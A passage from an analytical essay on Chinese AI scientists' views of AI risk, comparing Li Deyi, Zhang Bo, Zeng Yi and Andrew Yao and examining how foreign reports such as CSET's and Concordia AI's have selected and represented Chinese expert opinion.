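The London meeting, on April 17–19, 2026, dealt mainly with misuse. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the meeting's statement in full. The signatories predict that people with very few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They judge that some damage is now likely because preparation has lagged, but that urgent action can still limit it. They expect the same pattern in biology, but more slowly. Within two years, leading systems had gone from performing well below doctoral-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, designing laboratory procedures and finding out why experiments fail.

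The signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, and to write this into a legal agreement. They also want trusted defenders to get early access so they can repair weaknesses first. For biology, the signatories want developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of training data and governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They single out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer cannot recall one after release.

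A joint statement is a compromise, so not every sentence in it can be taken as Yao's personal view. Misuse is clearly a concern of his own, though. In December 2025, at a scientific forum in Yunnan, he warned that malicious users could use language models to help synthesise harmful DNA, as Science and Technology Daily (2025) reported. The London signatories mention loss of control only as one of the risks still ahead, which probably reflects the subject of the meeting more than Yao's ranking of the dangers.

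He is not pessimistic about the technology. In the July 2025 interview, he said that people everywhere could have better lives if safety governance worked well. The London statement similarly argues that a catastrophe would destroy public trust and waste AI's benefits, much as Chernobyl set back nuclear power. An optimist could accept this argument without expecting superintelligence to turn against humans.

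### The four compared

| | Does danger need consciousness or desires? | Can people control machines that surpass them? | What should people do now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Deyi | Does not say; assumes robots lack human desires | Expects partnership, without explaining what would secure it | Teach machines well and, in driving, hand over authority in stages |
| Zhang Bo | Not for today's failures; links catastrophe to "subjective consciousness" | No; such machines need restrictions | Build robust, explainable AI; evaluate and supervise it; cooperate abroad |
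| Zeng Yi | No; systems without understanding are already dangerous | Nobody yet knows how | Put safety first, slow down and create an international body |
| Andrew Yao | Does not make it a condition | Uncertain, since guarantees are missing | Test before release, restrict dangerous capabilities and coordinate between states |

Li and Zeng differ most on consciousness. Li does not count it as part of intelligence, while Zeng wants a future superintelligence to have empathy because he does not trust rules that people impose on it. Li's machine would have only the goals people gave it, including any mistaken ones. Zeng's could have good values of its own, but it might also reject human values. Neither view has much bearing on misuse, because the motive there comes from the attacker.

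Of the three, Zhang has the most in common with Li. The 2018 paper that Li signed lists nearly the same faults in deep learning as Zhang's 2020 paper, and both men look to better engineering for solutions. Li's method of training a driving brain, which gives it freedom in steps, offers a practical way to handle the tension Zhang sees between intelligence and control. Zhang could accept this for a car, because a skilled driver can recognise its mistakes.

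Li thinks it will become normal for machines to surpass the people who teach them. Zhang says that if this happens, people will lose control. If Li's forecast and Zhang's claim are both right, people will lose control unless someone finds a way to prevent it. Li expects people and machines to be partners instead, but he doesn't answer the reasoning behind Zhang's claim.

Li says little about what to do now, though he may well support the others' proposals on misuse, testing and agreements between states. His essay asked whether people were ready for what was coming. In an interview that appeared the same month, Zeng argued that they should slow down until they were.

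The ease of copying AI skills, which impressed Li in 2016, is also a reason for him to take the London proposals seriously. A skill at breaking into hospital computers can be copied as easily as any other, and once anyone can download a model that has it, nobody can take it back.

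## How Concordia AI and foreign analysts have treated Li's views

*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) mentions Li once, in an endnote about the Chinese military. The report, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, was meant to establish from public sources who in China was working towards general AI. It describes some 30 organisations that pursue it through ordinary machine learning, brain-inspired AI or links between brains and computers, and Li does not appear in any of those descriptions.

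### The CSET endnote

The endnote starts with two writers at the Academy of Military Sciences who by 2018 had called for more research on using general AI and superintelligence in weapons. Hannas and colleagues then add that "their more famous comrade" Li had also addressed general AI. They cite his "Ten Questions and Answers", a six-page journal article from 2021, but do not report any of the answers.

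This shows that Li was interested in general AI, as his other writings also make plain, but not that he wanted it in weapons. A hurried reader could easily think he did, because he is cited alongside two military writers. The endnote adds to the confusion by misspelling the first writer's name, 李立伟 (Li Liwei), as "Li Dewei", which is very close to Li Deyi.

Li's earlier one-page foreword posed ten questions without answering them. Judging by its title, the 2021 article answers them, so readers can consult the article itself for his views at that time on the dangers of general AI.

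The report may include Li by chance. Hannas and colleagues built their database from speakers at conferences on general AI, staff of brain-inspired AI institutes and keyword searches of Chinese journals. But the endnote also credits a personal communication from John Chen in April 2022, and they thank Chen elsewhere for reviewing the report. He probably suggested the reference to Li about three months before publication.

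The report also quotes eleven Chinese scientists to show that the research establishment welcomes general AI. Li is not among them, but Zeng Yi is, although Hannas and colleagues remark that one would expect him to oppose it. They quote his 2019 remark that some general ability could make AI more robust. Zeng was talking about safety, and they counted the remark as support for general AI. That is a fair reading, but someone researching a different question would have classified the remark differently.

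Hannas and colleagues list AI safety research and attention to controlling AI among the possible signs that a country is progressing towards general AI. If Li had published a warning about loss of control, they could have counted it as another sign of Chinese ambition.

Hannas and colleagues also use "optimistic" in a sense that can mislead. They cite an international survey of researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, in which the median Chinese respondent expected human-level machine intelligence within 28 years and the median American within 76. They call the Chinese respondents more optimistic, meaning that those respondents expected it sooner. A person can expect general AI soon and still fear it, as Andrew Yao's statements show. Li expects machines to surpass people, but this alone doesn't make him an optimist about the consequences.

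CSET's later report *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* also uses public statements by leading scientists to trace different Chinese routes to general AI. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, another later CSET report, examines the scientists' actual research, because earlier reports had identified them by what they claimed to be pursuing.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI (安远AI) is a social enterprise in Beijing that advises on AI safety, supports researchers in the field and promotes international cooperation. It publishes an English newsletter, translations of Chinese experts' work and a series of reports called *State of AI Safety in China*. It says it takes no money from governments or political groups but has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore.

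Concordia AI started the series because it thought international understanding of Chinese thinking on AI safety was limited, according to the executive summary reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*. The first edition came out in October 2023, and the organisation's chief executive, Brian Tse, shared it with other participants at the Bletchley Park summit. Staff later briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind. Many foreigners who work on AI policy have therefore learned about Chinese expert opinion through Concordia AI's selection of it.

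*The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024) updated the first edition with 107 slides in May 2024. Its text does not mention Li, and its scope would explain this even if he had been writing regularly about safety. It covered the most capable general models and narrow systems with dangerous abilities, such as tools for bioengineering, but left out low-risk narrow systems and autonomous weapons. Li's practical work on safety concerns driverless vehicles, which fit neither of the included categories. The list of technical papers was restricted to large models and AI for scientific research, and Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledged that this excluded many safety papers on smaller models.

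The section on expert opinion mostly covers the months since October 2023. It reports the red lines that Yao and others agreed in Beijing, and a new discussion about how much developers should spend on safety. Signatories of the IDAIS statements had called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. Three prominent figures in Chinese AI, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, preferred a minimum of between 10% and 20% of money or staff. The section also covers early warnings about AI and biological weapons, and two scientists who had raised the risks of general AI with Party or political audiences.

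The report on Chinese AI safety also omits Zhang Bo and Zeng Yi, two of the people in China best known for worrying about AI. Both had warned publicly about advanced AI by then, and Zeng had signed the Beijing statement that the report describes. The omission of Li is therefore very weak evidence about what he thinks.

The first issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, announced a particular focus on extreme risks. Later issues have covered officials as well as scientists. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) led with a warning against unrestrained AI competition that one of China's seven top officials had given at Davos. The newsletter also carries less alarming news. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of general AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near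 term.

### Other collections of Chinese statements

The other foreign surveys each had a narrower focus than what Chinese scientists think in general. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compared public statements by leading technical and policy figures in the two countries. They searched by keyword and gave priority to senior people. Li is senior enough, but he seldom writes about "risk" or "loss of control", so a keyword search may have missed him.

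MIRI collected signs that China might be willing to coordinate on AI, so it quotes officials as well as scientists such as Zeng. The collection includes a 2023 statement by Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". It also includes Xi Jinping's agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. The word "promising" is in the title, so readers know what kind of evidence to expect.

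Singer and colleagues (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) chose experts who had built China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, and found that they seemed genuinely concerned about catastrophe. That finding is important, but it may not extend to other Chinese scientists, because founders of a safety body are more likely than others to worry about safety.

The Logogram newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* concentrates on Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo rather than Li, though its title is broad enough to include him. It examines their speeches in much more depth than a list of quotations could, but three people are a small basis for judging what Chinese scientists in general think.

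### Selection or silence?

Li's treatment may reflect how writers choose whom to cite. Those who want to show that China takes AI risk seriously look for people who have voiced concern, while those who study general AI or the military look for people who are building the technology. Li's research and employer put him in the second group, which would explain why he appears in CSET's endnote but not in Concordia AI's 2024 report.

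Selection of this kind clearly happens, since the publications state their criteria openly, but the resulting groups overlap. At least four of the eleven scientists whom Hannas and colleagues quote in favour of general AI also appear in collections about risk. Zhou and colleagues quote Gao Wen, the director of Pengcheng Lab, because he wrote in Party newspapers in late 2023 that general AI could lead to the extinction of humanity. Their report also includes Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute in Beijing devoted to building general AI. Zeng is in MIRI's collection, and Huang is in the Logogram essay.

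So these collections can include a scientist who builds general AI if he also says that it could be catastrophic. They can also include people with military positions. Zhou and colleagues excluded autonomous weapons, but they still reported the view of an engineer at a committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, that losing control of AI could threaten humanity's existence.

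The simpler explanation is that Li has said little about catastrophic risk, so analysts have had little to quote. This fits his writings better, since they mention the subject only in passing. His January 2026 essay also came out too late for CSET's 2022 report or Concordia AI's 2024 report.

Concordia AI's coverage of the think tank supports the same conclusion. Its editors reported an argument that loss of control was a lower priority, so they might well have reported a similar argument from a famous academician, but Li has not made a sustained one. He mostly writes about other subjects, and a newsletter about AI risk has no obvious reason to cover an essay on the history of civilisation.

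Li's silence is thus the better of the two explanations, though the evidence for it comes mainly from his own texts. The collections add little evidence, since Concordia AI's 2024 report also omitted Zhang Bo and Zeng. Selection instead explains why English readers encounter so many worried Chinese scientists and so few indifferent ones.

### Judging Chinese opinion from English sources

A collection of warnings from senior Chinese AI scientists can prove that serious concern exists in China, which many foreigners doubted, but it cannot show how common that concern is. Suppose 15 of China's 100 most senior AI scientists have warned of extinction, five have publicly dismissed the idea, and 80 have said nothing. A complete collection of warnings would contain the same 15 names if the other 85 had all dismissed the idea.

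Summaries tend to lose this distinction. Zhou and colleagues wrote of "a small but influential group" of experts who had agreed on red lines. The introduction to the Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Ng and Tse from the same month, described the Chinese government and AI community as "well-aware" of the risks and working to tackle them. The two descriptions are compatible, since people can be aware of a risk without being alarmed by it, but someone who saw only the second might assume that Li shared the group's concern.

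If selection were the main reason for Li's absence, readers could correct for it by looking elsewhere, such as in technical journals and Chinese newspapers, where his opinions on catastrophe would presumably appear. But if he has mostly been silent, further searching will not help much, and it would be wrong to assume that he either agrees with the IDAIS statements or dissents from them.

Surveys avoid part of this problem because they also reach people who have never made a public statement. In April 2024, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm (*Survey*, 2024). A month earlier, the Shanghai news outlet The Paper ran a poll in which 63% of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control, according to Zhou and colleagues.

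Neither sample represents the Chinese public. The students attended the country's two most prestigious universities, more than two-thirds of The Paper's respondents were under 35, and it was unclear what "loss of control" meant in The Paper's question. But the answers are compatible, since a person can expect AI to be good for society on the whole and still think it might escape control. Li's hopes for longer lives and more creative work are relevant to the question put to the students but hardly to the one in The Paper.

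The *China x AI Reference List* (2025), a reading guide to Chinese AI policy, advises people who do not read Chinese against forming strong views from a few selected sources. Li's case supports this advice, because his main English-language paper is about the physics of machine cognition, and a reader would have to go to his Chinese interview and essays to learn that he once held AI in awe and later asked whether people were ready for it.
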